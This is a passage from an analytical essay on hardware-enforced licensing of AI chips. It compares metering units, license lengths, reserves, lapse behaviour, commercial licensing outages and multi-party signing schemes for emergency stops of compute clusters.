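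The tensor-core reading leaves out arithmetic on the chip's ordinary cores. In each of an H100's processing units, the ordinary cores do 256 operations per cycle, a sixteenth of the 4,096 that the tensor cores do. The omission is small for AI work, and a license for AI chips could reasonably ignore it.

A bigger problem is deciding what counts as one operation. Rubin's peak rate is 4 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers. If every operation counted equally, an owner training with 4-bit numbers at these rates would use up the allowance almost nine times as fast as one using 16-bit numbers. If the license gave operations on shorter formats less weight, the meter would have to distinguish the formats. The reading that Pedersen and colleagues used records only whether the tensor cores are busy, so it doesn't distinguish them.

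Counting the cycles in which tensor cores are busy could be a reasonable compromise for licensing. An idle chip would use none of its allowance, and the meter wouldn't need to identify the number format. The meter could also count these cycles directly, avoiding a source of noise in the published method, which multiplies an average by a momentary clock reading. The signer would still need to set a separate allowance for each chip model.

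"Operation" has another meaning in Petrie's block design, where each block counts only its own additions or routing steps. An idle chip keeps its allowance as long as the power stays on. But some blocks will be on busier paths than others, and the chip will start to give wrong results when the first block uses up its allowance. The signer would have to set allowances based on the busiest blocks.

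### Memory, links and energy

Memory traffic measures how much data the chip moves rather than how much it calculates. An H100 can do about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Training on large batches usually does more arithmetic than that per byte, so it is limited by the tensor cores. Generating text for one user at a time usually does less, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new word or part of a word, so it is limited by memory. A memory allowance could therefore restrict a chatbot company more than a laboratory training a new model, which is probably the reverse of what a regulator would want.

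Traffic between chips is more useful for detecting large training runs, since thousands of chips can train one model only if they exchange results. The BIS example of a fixed set of accelerators with slow connections to the outside also limited traffic. But developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A traffic limit that constrains today's training runs might not constrain the next generation's, so traffic seems better suited to a supplementary limit than to the main allowance.

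Energy is attractive because an inspector could check it from outside the chip, by comparing the chips' reported total with the data center's existing electricity meter. An H100 card running at its full 350 watts would use about 55 kilowatt-hours in the 158 hours of the sample license. The comparison would be rough because cooling and other equipment also use power. Ansari also points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way.

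An energy allowance would reward efficiency, because chips usually do more work per unit of energy when they run below full power. Owners can limit the card to as little as 200 watts, so they could get more computing from the same license by running more slowly. It is also hard to tell what the energy was used for. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) describes current techniques for attributing a GPU's energy use as inaccurate, inflexible or outdated. That matters less for a license that limits only total energy than for one that counts different kinds of work at different rates.

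### Meters the owner can't reset

AI chips already have counters for most of these quantities. The H100 tracks arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power. Engineers use these performance counters to find faults and speed up programs, so the user can control and reset them. For licensing, O'Gara and colleagues instead call for secure meters that the user can't alter and that reset only under permitted conditions, such as a license renewal.

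The connection between the meter and the rest of the licensing mechanism also needs protection, because an attacker could change a correct count before it reaches the circuit that compares it with the allowance. Petrie adds that the chip must make this comparison often, and suggests tying it to frequent, necessary operations that are difficult to disable. Several meters would help, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

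Intel's On Demand program for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips had some of these features. Customers could pay once to unlock a function permanently or pay based on use, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* explains.

Intel's technical documentation for the program describes a "meter certificate" stored in each processor. It contains the processor's identification number, a running counter of the time the processor has been powered on, and a separate counter for each licensed feature. By default, one unit on these counters is one second. The running counter only goes up. An outsider can ask the processor for a hash of the memory that holds the certificate. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Where the hardware supports it, the processor signs the reply.

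Counting seconds kept the meter simple. Each counter has four bytes, enough for 136 years of seconds. A four-byte counter of H100 clock cycles would overflow in less than three seconds, so a license meter that counted cycles would need a longer counter. Eight bytes would last more than 300 years.

On Demand covered only add-on features, such as QuickAssist, which speeds up encryption and compression, and Software Guard Extensions, which isolates sensitive code. TechSpot lists six of them. The processor's ordinary cores worked without an On Demand license, so their use went uncounted. The certificate records time rather than operations, so it can't show how much work a feature did in a given second. It also has no allowance that runs down to zero. The meter was for billing, and customers had little reason to attack it with laboratory equipment.

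The program has since ended. Intel archived its public repository on 10 November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that On Demand is absent from the Xeon 6 processors. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits already in the chips they had bought. Their complaint was about the price, and the metering may have worked well. Still, chipmakers considering license meters have an example of how customers react when hardware they own won't fully work without a license.

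Ansari rates on-chip metering for AI governance as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness levels, which is for mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype. The rating covers Petrie's security blocks, the guarantee processor and adapted performance counters. Ansari considers the adapted counters the cheapest, because the circuits already exist, but also the weakest against an attacker, because firmware can access them. The guarantee processor could count operations without counting the same work twice.

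Ansari prefers guarantee processors for international verification but recommends adapted counters for regulating cooperative companies domestically in the near term. The cluster measurements support using counters this way, since they show that existing counters are accurate enough when nobody interferes with them. Neither recommendation includes security blocks. That seems right for metering, even if security blocks turn out to be the best way to stop a chip, because thousands of separate counts that restart at every power-on would not give a regulator a reliable total for the chip.

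## How long each license should last

After choosing a unit, the signer must decide how many units each license should grant. A chip with a small allowance stops soon after its renewals stop, but its owner has to renew more often, and any renewal can fail. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of the allowance as an open research question, noting only that more frequent renewal has both benefits and drawbacks. A simple model can quantify the trade-off.

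### Reserve and license length

Suppose a chip requests a new license when it has *s* days of use left, and each license adds *T* days. If the connection fails just as the chip makes its request, the owner has *s* days to restore it. If the signer decides to stop renewing licenses just after granting one, the chip can run for another *s* + *T* days. If the chips' renewals are spread evenly over time, they have an average of *s* + *T*/2 days left.

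An owner who has also saved *k* unused licenses can add *kT* days to the total. The table shows what happens with a three-day reserve.

| License length | Longest use after the signer stops | Average use after the signer stops | Longest use with ten saved licenses | Renewals in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33 days | 18 days | 333 days | 61 |
| 7 days | 10 days | 6.5 days | 80 days | 261 |
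| 1 day | 4 days | 3.5 days | 14 days | 1,825 |
| Half a day | 3.5 days | 3.25 days | 8.5 days | 3,650 |

All four chips can survive a three-day outage, so moving from weekly to daily licenses cuts the longest delay from ten days to four without making honest owners more vulnerable. Moving from daily to half-daily licenses shortens the delay by only half a day and doubles the number of renewals. To stop chips much faster than that, the signer would have to reduce the reserve, which would make honest owners more vulnerable.

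In the 2025 paper, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or use another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. But how long a chip can keep running without a connection depends on how much unused allowance it holds, rather than on the license length. A chip on daily licenses can run through a three-day outage if it lets unspent allowance add up, as Petrie's security blocks do, while a chip on weekly licenses can run through only an hour's outage if it waits until the last hour to request the next license.

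Unspent allowance protects a chip during a communications outage only while the power stays on. A security block's allowance returns to zero when it restarts, so a storm that cut off both power and communications would leave the chip with none, however large its reserve had been. In the firmware design, the chip would lose the rest of its current license but could load another from memory. A spare license file therefore protects better against this kind of outage than unspent allowance does, but it also lets the chip keep running after the signer stops issuing licenses.

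Short licenses don't help if the signer issues them in large batches. Thirty daily licenses delivered together allow as much use as one monthly license, though a restart wastes less of it. The signer has to limit the total use it has approved that the chip hasn't yet used up. The model also counts days of use, which an owner could spread over many months if the licenses had no enforceable expiry date.

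### How much a few days matter

Long licenses are probably good enough to deter theft. If a thief stole a chip on monthly licenses and had no saved licenses, they would get at most 33 days of use from it, less than 2% of a five-year life. Daily licenses would reduce that to four days, but the chip would be a poor investment either way.

An emergency stop is more demanding. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 20% of peak reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 5.8 days. With weekly licenses, the cluster would on average have enough computing left to reach the threshold after the signer stopped issuing licenses, but with daily licenses it would not. A cluster of a million H100s would need only about 14 hours, well within a three-day reserve, so shorter licenses alone wouldn't keep it below the threshold.

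The signer might issue long licenses in normal times and shorter ones when the risk seems higher. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a similar approach for firmware updates, in which a guarantee processor would block the chip unless the owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months. The interval could become shorter or longer as circumstances changed.

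But shortening the interval doesn't affect licenses that chips already have. If the signer switched from monthly to daily licenses, some chips wouldn't need to renew for another 30 days. The signer would have to make the change well before the emergency, when the case for giving every owner extra work might still be weak.

### Fuses that can burn only once

In the firmware design, Petrie would record spent licenses in spare fuses, which may number only in the tens or hundreds. The simplest method burns one fuse for each license, which O'Gara and colleagues consider practical only for events as infrequent as license activations. An ordinary binary counter would need far fewer bits, but it has to change ones back to zeros, which fuses can't do.

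With 100 fuses and a five-year life, a chip can renew its license about once every 18 days. With only ten fuses, it can renew about twice a year. Weekly renewal would take 261 fuses. If there are too few fuses, Petrie proposes allowing more use per license, though the chip then takes longer to stop. An 18-day license with a three-day reserve allows up to 21 days of use after the signer stops issuing licenses.

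Licenses could be shorter if chips had a shorter working life. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last around three years, in which case 100 fuses would allow a renewal every 11 days. But a chip still in use in its fourth year would have no fuses left and couldn't accept another license.

Restarts use up fuses too, because a chip in the firmware design starts a new license each time. If the owner restarts the chip every 30 days, an 18-day license would run out before the next restart. The chip would then need two licenses every 30 days, or about 122 in five years. That is more than 100 fuses allow, so the signer would have to make each license last the full 30 days.

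A future chip could have more of this memory. Each of Petrie's blocks without random numbers has 2,000 antifuses, which would allow daily renewal for five years with 175 left over. If each restart wiped out a reserve of three to four days and the owner rebuilt it with daily licenses, the remaining antifuses would cover about 50 restarts, or one every five weeks. They would cover many more if the signer issued a single larger license after each restart.

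The blocks that use no cryptography would still need monthly licenses, because daily renewal would reveal up to 91,250 secret bits per block over five years, more than nine times as many as a block holds. This wouldn't normally delay stopping a chip, since the chip also needs its other blocks, which could be on daily licenses. It would cause a delay if an attacker had already defeated the other types of block.

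### The signer's workload

Petrie's main type of block avoids the memory limit but creates more work for the signer. The 2025 paper's nonce estimate assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses a day for each block. At that rate, the signer would make two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would make about 230,000 a second. The firmware design needs only one license per chip at a time, so renewing licenses daily for a million chips would take about 12 signatures a second.

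A modern server can compute 23,000 signatures a second. But Petrie recommends keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules, protected devices that sign messages without releasing the key. These modules are typically slower, so the signer would probably need several. If three separate bodies had to sign every license, each would need this capacity.

Demand would peak after power failures, when many chips need licenses at once. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would send 100 million requests. A signer equipped only for the average load would take 72 minutes to answer them, even if it served no other customers. The signer would therefore need ample spare capacity, or owners would need to restart their clusters in stages.

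### Renewal by hand

At an air-gapped site, someone has to carry the requests out and the licenses back in. The files would be a manageable size. For 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, the nonces would take up 1.6 gigabytes, and the replies about 6.4 gigabytes if each contained a 64-byte signature. Most of the work would be inspecting and transporting the files, which daily licenses would require every day.

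The journey also affects how large the reserve has to be. If a round trip takes two days and the operator wants three spare days for delays, the chips must request new licenses when five days remain. With weekly licenses, they could run for up to 12 days after the signer stops. Chips at a connected site on daily licenses could run for four, so the regulator would be slowest to stop chips at the sites it can observe least.

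Commercial licensing already has a manual version of this exchange. The network-equipment maker Cisco lets customers with isolated equipment check licenses in and out by copying and pasting information between each product and Cisco's website. For more than about 30 devices, it recommends a license server on the customer's premises instead, partly because that makes faulty equipment easier to replace.

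An AI data center with thousands of chips would need a similar way to handle requests in bulk. A local server could gather the requests into one file and distribute the replies. But the server couldn't be allowed to hold the signing key, because the site could then renew its own licenses after the signer had refused.

### The intervals designers have proposed

Published proposals mention license lengths from half a day to a month, but mostly as examples or as assumptions in a calculation. CNAS calls for a "periodically renewed" license key, but the summary of its report gives no interval. Petrie's 2024 paper says the regulator should choose the number of licenses per chip to limit the burden on owners while still being able to halt chips in an emergency.

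None of these numbers is based on an estimate of how quickly a regulator would need to stop the chips. For a connected data center using security blocks, daily licenses with a reserve of a few days seem reasonable, because shorter licenses would add little benefit. Existing chips with few spare fuses would probably need licenses lasting several weeks. Licenses that long would be suitable for deterring theft but much less useful for an emergency stop.

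### What web certificates can teach

Websites already rely on signed files that expire. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate from an issuer who vouches that a particular public key belongs to that site. If the certificate has expired, the browser warns the visitor. The issuer can revoke a certificate early if, for example, someone else takes control of the site's address, but the browser has to find out about the revocation.

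The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum length of a certificate. Its first rules allowed 60 months, and by 2025 the limit was 398 days. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) will reduce it to 47 days. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted for the change, five issuers abstained and none voted against it. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the steps: 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029.

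Unreliable revocation was one of the main reasons. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser may have to contact another server, which can be slow or fail to reply. Issuers also sometimes miss the deadline for revoking bad certificates, which is 24 hours in some cases. DigiCert, an issuer, says browsers often ignore revocation information. Expiry needs no message from anyone, and the ballot calls its enforcement "incredibly reliable". The ballot also argues that the facts in a certificate become less trustworthy with age, and that short lifetimes make it easier to replace weak cryptography.

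DigiCert explains the 47-day limit as one long month of 31 days, half a 30-day month and one day to spare. The model for chips uses the same calculation, in which an owner who renews every 31 days has 16 days left to fix a failed renewal. The long phase-in may also be worth copying, since it gives owners several years to automate renewals before the shortest limit applies.

The case for expiry is stronger for chips than for websites, because the owner of a diverted chip wants to block revocation messages. A browser user wants to know about a revoked certificate, so better software could make revocation work more often for websites.

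The reliability of expiry on the web doesn't carry over to chips. Browsers check the expiry dates of website certificates on behalf of visitors, who have no reason to set their own clocks back. A chip has to enforce its license against whoever physically possesses it, and that person may be able to tamper with its clock or meter.

An expired certificate is also less disruptive than an expired chip license. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* reproduces the issuer TWCA's reasons for abstaining from the vote. TWCA considered the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic, and warned that sites unable to automate their renewals might go back to unencrypted connections, for which browsers show only a small warning. Those sites would keep running, whereas a chip that stops computing without a license leaves its owner no such fallback, so the owner has a much greater need for a reserve.

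The CA/Browser Forum's 47-day limit on website certificates is a poor guide to how long a chip license should last. The Forum was limiting how long a bad certificate could mislead a site's visitors, and it could assume that nearly all renewals would go through. A regulator planning an emergency stop has to consider how much computing every chip could do after all renewals end. In 47 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the EU's compute threshold eight times over.

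## What the chip does when its license lapses

However long licenses last, some chips will use up their allowance before a new one arrives. Both of Petrie's designs then halt the chip, with no grace period or slower mode. O'Gara and colleagues would also allow a design that keeps a lapsed chip working at reduced capacity.

Engineers call a chip fail-closed if it stops whenever it has no valid license, and fail-open if it keeps working when it can't renew or check its license. Between these extremes, a chip could refuse only new jobs, slow down, or run for a short grace period before it stops.

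### Two owners the chip can't tell apart

A chip can't distinguish a cable cut by a digger from one unplugged by an owner to escape the regulator, so whatever the designer allows after an accident is also available to an owner who disconnects on purpose. The table compares an honest owner who reconnects five days after the lapse with an owner who stays disconnected for a year.

| Response to a lapse | Work done in five days | Work done in a year |
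|---|---|---|
| Full stop | None | None |
| Refusal of new jobs only | Up to five days' work, from jobs already running | Up to a year's work, from jobs already running |
| Throttling to 10% | Half a day's work | 36.5 days' work |
| Three-day grace period, then a full stop | Three days' work | Three days' work |
| Fail-open | Five days' work | A year's work |

Duration is the only difference between an unintended outage and a deliberate one that the design can use. Unintended outages usually end within days, while a deliberate one lasts as long as the owner likes. A grace period and the reserve that a chip holds before the lapse both provide a fixed amount of extra use, which helps an honest owner without giving much to one who causes an outage deliberately.

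A fail-open license restrains only owners who cooperate. Designing the chip so that it keeps running without a renewal but stops when it receives a signed refusal would not solve this, because the messages pass through the owner's network and the owner could withhold the refusal. A fail-open license could still work as a reporting system, in which the signer notices that a chip has stopped renewing and sends an inspector to enforce the license.

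A chip that refuses only new jobs must recognise where one job ends and the next begins. A training run can last for months, and a program that answers chatbot users may never finish. An owner who expected the license to lapse could keep one long job open and give it new work.

Throttling limits the rate of work but not the total. A stolen chip throttled to 10% would still do half a year's normal work over five years. At the same 10% rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the EU's compute threshold in 58 days instead of 5.8. To keep that cluster below the threshold for a year, the designer would have to throttle the chips to less than 1.6% of their normal rate, which for most honest owners would be little better than shutting them off.

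Restricting one capability may be more useful than restricting the whole chip. If a lapsed chip could still calculate but could exchange very little data with other chips, it could run a model small enough to fit on one chip. A hospital that relied on such a model could keep using it, while most large training runs would stop. Owners of models that need several chips would still lose service, and the restriction would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

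Throttling also works better before the lapse than after it. In a scheme that counts clock cycles, a chip could halve its clock rate when its reserve ran low. A three-day reserve would then last six days without giving the owner any additional computing. The owner's staff would easily notice the slowdown.

### How NVIDIA's virtual GPUs lapse

NVIDIA already sells a product that slows down and then stops without a license. Its virtual GPU software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a server. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, each virtual machine leases a license from a license server when it starts. The lease lasts one day by default, but customers can set it to between ten minutes and a week. A machine that loses its connection after starting can run for up to a day before it warns the user that its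 license is expiring.

A machine that can't get a license at startup still runs at full capability at first. After 20 minutes, the software caps graphics at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap drops to three frames a second and CUDA stops working, which would end most AI jobs. The machine keeps requesting a license throughout. In one sample log, six requests fail in a little over a minute and the seventh succeeds. Once licensed, the machine regains full capability, although some programs may need a restart.

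This arrangement suits customers who have paid but temporarily lost contact with the server. The 20 minutes and 24 hours run from when the machine starts. A chip license would need to be stricter and record in protected memory how much of the grace period the chip had used. Otherwise, each restart could begin a new grace period.

A customer's license server can also keep issuing daily leases long after NVIDIA wants to cut the customer off. NVIDIA lets customers run the server in their own data center, disconnected from NVIDIA's systems, with up to eight backups. In recent versions, the file that authorises such a server is valid for three years. That may be a reasonable concession to a software customer, but it would make an emergency stop almost useless.

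For some uses, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone. In those cases the machine never requests a license, but its status command still reports that it has one.

NVIDIA sometimes has to treat even a paying customer's accidental fault as tampering. According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, the server refuses a license if its clock and the customer's differ by more than ten minutes. This guards against people who change their clocks, but a common cause of the mismatch is a computer that failed to adjust for daylight saving time.

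NVIDIA's product shows that a GPU supplier can combine a grace period, throttling and a stop in a commercial service. NVIDIA updated its licensing guide on 5 November 2026, so the scheme is still in use. But software enforces the limits, and the customers have signed a contract, so the product provides little evidence about how well a chip would resist an owner willing to alter the hardware.

### A job that needs 10,000 chips

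Stopping a chip completely is most disruptive when thousands of chips train one model together, because the others usually have to wait for it. Suppose a job needs all of its 10,000 chips, and each renewal fails once in 100,000 times, independently of the others. At least one chip then stops in about 9.5% of renewal rounds (1 − 0.99999^10,000). With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to about 63%.

This example assumes that one in 100,000 license renewals fails, a rate chosen for illustration, not measured. The owner of a 10,000-chip cluster on daily licenses should then expect nine lapses in a 90-day training run, and the chance of having none is about one in 8,000. Weekly licenses would mean about 13 renewal rounds and a 27% chance of no lapses.

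The block design needs much more reliable renewals, because every block has its own license. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the cluster would need 100 million licenses in each round. To keep the chance of a lapse at 9.5%, a block's renewal could fail no more than once in a billion attempts.

A block whose license has lapsed can make the chip give wrong answers, so the owner might save faulty results before noticing. A monitor outside the blocks could pause the chip before the first block's license ran out. The monitor would need little protection against tampering, because an owner who disabled it would gain no extra computing.

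#### Checkpoints and spare chips

The computing time lost to a lapse depends largely on how often the training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which it can restart. With hourly checkpoints, a lapse destroys half an hour of work on average. If restarting takes another 15 minutes, each lapse wastes 7,500 chip-hours on a 10,000-chip cluster. Nine lapses would take up 6.75 hours of a 90-day run, or about 0.3%.

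That estimate assumes the owner has a spare licensed chip to replace the one that stopped. Without a spare, the whole cluster sits idle until that chip gets a license, losing 240,000 chip-hours a day. Spare chips don't weaken enforcement as long as they need licenses too. Checkpoints don't provide extra computing either, but if the signer refuses to license an owner's chips, the owner can keep the partly trained model and perhaps finish training it on other chips.

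#### Retries and warnings

Retries can make most random failures harmless. If each chip can retry once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a chip fails to renew once in ten billion rounds. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 chips' licenses lapses falls to one in a million per round.

Some failures will persist because part of the chip or its connection has broken. If one failure in a hundred is of this kind, the risk per round is about 0.1%, and the risk over 90 daily rounds is nearly 9%. Warnings help in these cases without giving the owner any additional computing. If a chip reports a failed renewal while it still has three days of use left, the owner can save the job and replace the chip before it stops.

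Retries also don't weaken enforcement if the signer resends the same license, because the chip will accept it only once. If the signer instead issued a new license every time an owner reported one missing, a dishonest owner could stockpile licenses by falsely reporting losses.

#### Staggered renewal

Staggering renewals spreads the signer's workload, but it can make a single large job more fragile. Suppose 10,000 chips running one job have weekly licenses and no reserve, and the signer's systems fail for six hours. If all the chips renew at the same moment each week, the failure has only a 3.6% chance of coinciding with the renewal. If renewals are spread evenly over the week, about 357 chips will stop, and so will the job. A cloud company running thousands of separate jobs would probably prefer losing 357 chips to risking all of them.

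Staggering renewals slightly strengthens enforcement against large jobs. If the signer stopped all renewals and each chip had a three-day reserve, the first chips would drop out on the third day and the last on the tenth, so the owner would have to keep shrinking the job. If all the chips had instead renewed together just before the signer stopped, the whole cluster could run for ten days.

#### The cost of a reserve

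The reserve gives retries and warnings time to work. Unlike them, it also lets every chip keep running after the signer has decided to stop it. A small reserve is enough for random failures, since an hour would leave time for many retries. A reserve of several days helps mainly during long outages that affect the whole site or the signer.

An owner can also lose a reserve without doing anything wrong. Petrie suggests adding circuits that detect electrical interference with a block and reset its allowance to zero. If a fault in a data center's power supply triggered these circuits, chips could stop even though the owner had renewed every license on time.

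### Faults that stop everything at once

The 9.5% calculation assumes that renewals fail independently, but a single fault can affect every machine at once. Retries and spare machines don't help in that case, because the spares have the same fault.

#### VMware, August 2008

VMware's ESX software runs many virtual machines on one server. When the clock on a server with the latest ESX update reached midnight on 12 August 2008, the software treated its license as expired. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the fault to a time limit that VMware had mistakenly left enabled in the released version. It was unclear how many customers were affected, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008).

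VMware's ESX software mostly behaved like a chip that refuses only new jobs. eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) included an account that running virtual machines were fine and that the only failures came when starting, resuming or moving machines. Ferguson (2008), in *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*, wrote that running machines shut down, but VMware's notice mentions only failures to start or move machines.

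Ferguson dates the emergency patch to 13 August and the full replacement to 14 August. Some customers apparently never received the emails about them, and VMware's *Updated U2 releases out; letter from Paul; build numbers* (2008) suggests spam filters and incomplete account records as possible reasons. Warnings about AI chips should therefore probably appear in the data center's monitoring system as well as in email.

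The case shows that a faulty check can disable equipment whose owner has a valid license. It provides no evidence about how often renewals fail, because the customers had no renewals due.

#### O2, December 2018

The British mobile operator O2 lost its data services at 04:30 on 6 December 2018, when a security certificate in software from its supplier Ericsson expired. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, says the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Finding a fix took about 12 hours, and O2 then restored services in stages so that returning traffic wouldn't overload the network. Tech Monitor (2018) reported related outages in an estimated 11 countries.

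Ericsson had written the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2 that it could cause a failure. Ofcom concluded that O2 had tested the software properly and could not feasibly have done more to prevent the outage. An owner of AI chips would depend on the manufacturer in the same way.

If a certificate in a chip's firmware expired, a reserve wouldn't help, because the check would fail while the chip still had allowance left. Petrie's designs avoid one version of this problem by storing the signer's public key directly, without a certificate that could expire.

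#### Cisco, May 2023

At 06:57 UTC on 9 May 2023, a certificate used by five models of Cisco's vEdge router expired. These routers connect a company's offices. Cisco explains that a router could keep passing traffic after losing contact with its controllers, until a timer ran out. But a restart reset the timer and left the router unable to rejoin the network, so Cisco told customers not to restart anything. Cisco did not publish how many routers were affected.

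The CyberWire's *Cisco vEdge SD-WAN devices subject to bricking* (2023) reported on 11 May that Cisco was rolling out fixes. On 13 May, Cisco was still revising its instructions for some older versions. The timer worked as a grace period, but an ordinary restart could end it without warning. An AI chip that lost its reserve at every restart would have the same weakness.

Cisco avoided this sort of failure with a different certificate, which identifies each device, by changing its software to accept genuine copies even after they had expired. This fail-open choice makes sense because a device's identity doesn't change. But a chip license has to show that the signer still approves of the chip's use, so accepting expired licenses would defeat its purpose.

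### Recovering from a lapse

A three-day reserve would have kept the chips running through a license-signer fault as long as O2's, and probably one as long as VMware's, but not through the four days Cisco needed for some older versions. Three cases are too few to determine the right reserve, but they suggest that a few hours would not be enough.

The chip also needs a way to recover if it does stop. Routers that had restarted during the Cisco fault were harder to repair, because someone had to reach them through a separate connection, such as a console cable. Cisco's instructions were then to set the router's clock back temporarily. VMware had suggested the same stopgap in 2008 but warned that it could disrupt databases and mail servers. A chip whose owner can't change its clock would need another remedy.

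A chip whose license has lapsed must still be able to request and accept new licenses and load corrected firmware. In the block design, the circuits that send nonces out and bring licenses in must therefore not depend on any block that needs a license.

In its 2008 notice, VMware answered a question about whether it could open an emergency licensing backdoor within the hour by saying that its code didn't contain one. The signer of chip licenses would probably face similar requests after a mass lapse, but any hostile owner who discovered how to use a built-in override could use it too. Issuing emergency licenses would be safer, since each would work on only one chip and grant a limited allowance. But they would help only if the chips could still check a license correctly.

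## Who can refuse a renewal: denial of service and coercion

An emergency license needs someone who is able and willing to sign it. An attacker could prevent the signer from signing by cutting its connection or destroying its keys. If a thief copied the keys instead, chips would keep running after the signer had refused to renew their licenses. A signer that is able to sign might also withhold renewals to win a concession from the chips' owner or the owner's government.

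Petrie gives countermeasures for lost and stolen keys but says little about a signer that abuses its position. The 2025 paper requires that nobody be able to exploit the security blocks to stop legitimate use. But Petrie leaves open who decides on renewals, mentioning only domestic regulators and parties to an international agreement as options.

### Destroyed keys and stolen keys

A reserve or hand-carried licenses can keep chips running when the connection is cut, but they can't replace signing keys that an attacker has destroyed. With weekly licenses and a three-day reserve, every chip would stop within ten days. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could then release firmware with a new public key, if lapsed chips can still load it. In the block design, the public key is part of the wiring, so the chips would never run again.

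Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, hardware security modules and strict physical security. But each complete backup is another copy that someone might steal. The signer could instead split a backup among five vaults so that the pieces from any three can rebuild the key. The key could then be recovered even if a fire destroyed two vaults, and a burglar would learn nothing useful from breaking into only two.

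The theft of a signing key could go unnoticed for much longer than its destruction. Owners would report a destroyed key within days because their chips would stop, but a thief with a copied key could issue licenses for years while every chip ran normally. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would expose 50,000 of them. Using separate batch keys works only if the signer stores them separately, because a break-in at a vault holding all 20 would expose every chip.

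Recovering from a theft is difficult in both designs. New firmware can replace a stolen key, but an owner who benefits from the stolen key has no reason to install the firmware. Recovery is even harder in the block design, because nobody can replace its key. Petrie's mix of block types would help if each type used different keys and the signer kept them in different places, because a chip needs licenses for all its blocks.

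The manufacturer's key for signing firmware is just as valuable to a thief as the key for signing licenses. Petrie (2024) notes that an attacker might steal it or persuade an employee to create a modified version of the firmware. Even if several governments shared the signing of licenses, they could still lose control through one employee at the chipmaker, so firmware should also need more than one signature.

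A saboteur could also hide a fault in the chips during design or manufacture, either to avoid the license check or to stop chips that have valid licenses. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If the saboteur had altered 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to examine 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. They would need about 3,000 if only 0.1% were altered. Sampling therefore protects well against a fault that could stop a whole country's chips, but is likely to miss one in a handful of chips, which an owner could replace.

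### The arithmetic of shared signing

To protect against the theft of a regulator's key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. If a license needs *k* signatures from a group of *n*, a thief would have to steal *k* keys. But a small number of signers could also block a license by refusing. If four of five must sign, for example, any two can block it. In general, blocking a license takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

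The table also shows how often no license would be available if each signer were out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Signers who can block | Time with no license available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.000005% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |
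| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 5% |

The numbers in the second and third columns always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed group of signers, requiring more signatures makes a rogue approval harder but a refusal easier. A designer who wants to make both harder has to add signers. For example, if approval and refusal should each take three parties, the group needs five members.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a small mistake in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* when they say that a state with *n* − *k* votes could block new rules by itself. It would need *n* − *k* + 1. Under a rule of two out of three, for example, *n* − *k* is one, and the other two signers can outvote any single member. A state that negotiated for exactly *n* − *k* votes would therefore have no veto.

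A single signer that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Requiring any two of three such signers cuts the time without renewals to 2.6 hours, while requiring all three raises it to 260. A three-day reserve would cover all 260 hours if they came in short interruptions. But if one of three required signers failed for 88 hours in a row, about 9% of chips on weekly licenses and about two-thirds of those on daily licenses would exhaust the reserve before the signer recovered. The daily share is higher because more of those chips would come up for renewal early in the outage.

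The 0.03% figure depends heavily on the signers failing independently. If all three used the same signing software and a fault in it stopped them 0.1% of the time, licenses would be unavailable about 0.13% of the time, more than four times as often. Deliberate refusals are even less likely to be independent, since allied governments may refuse together.

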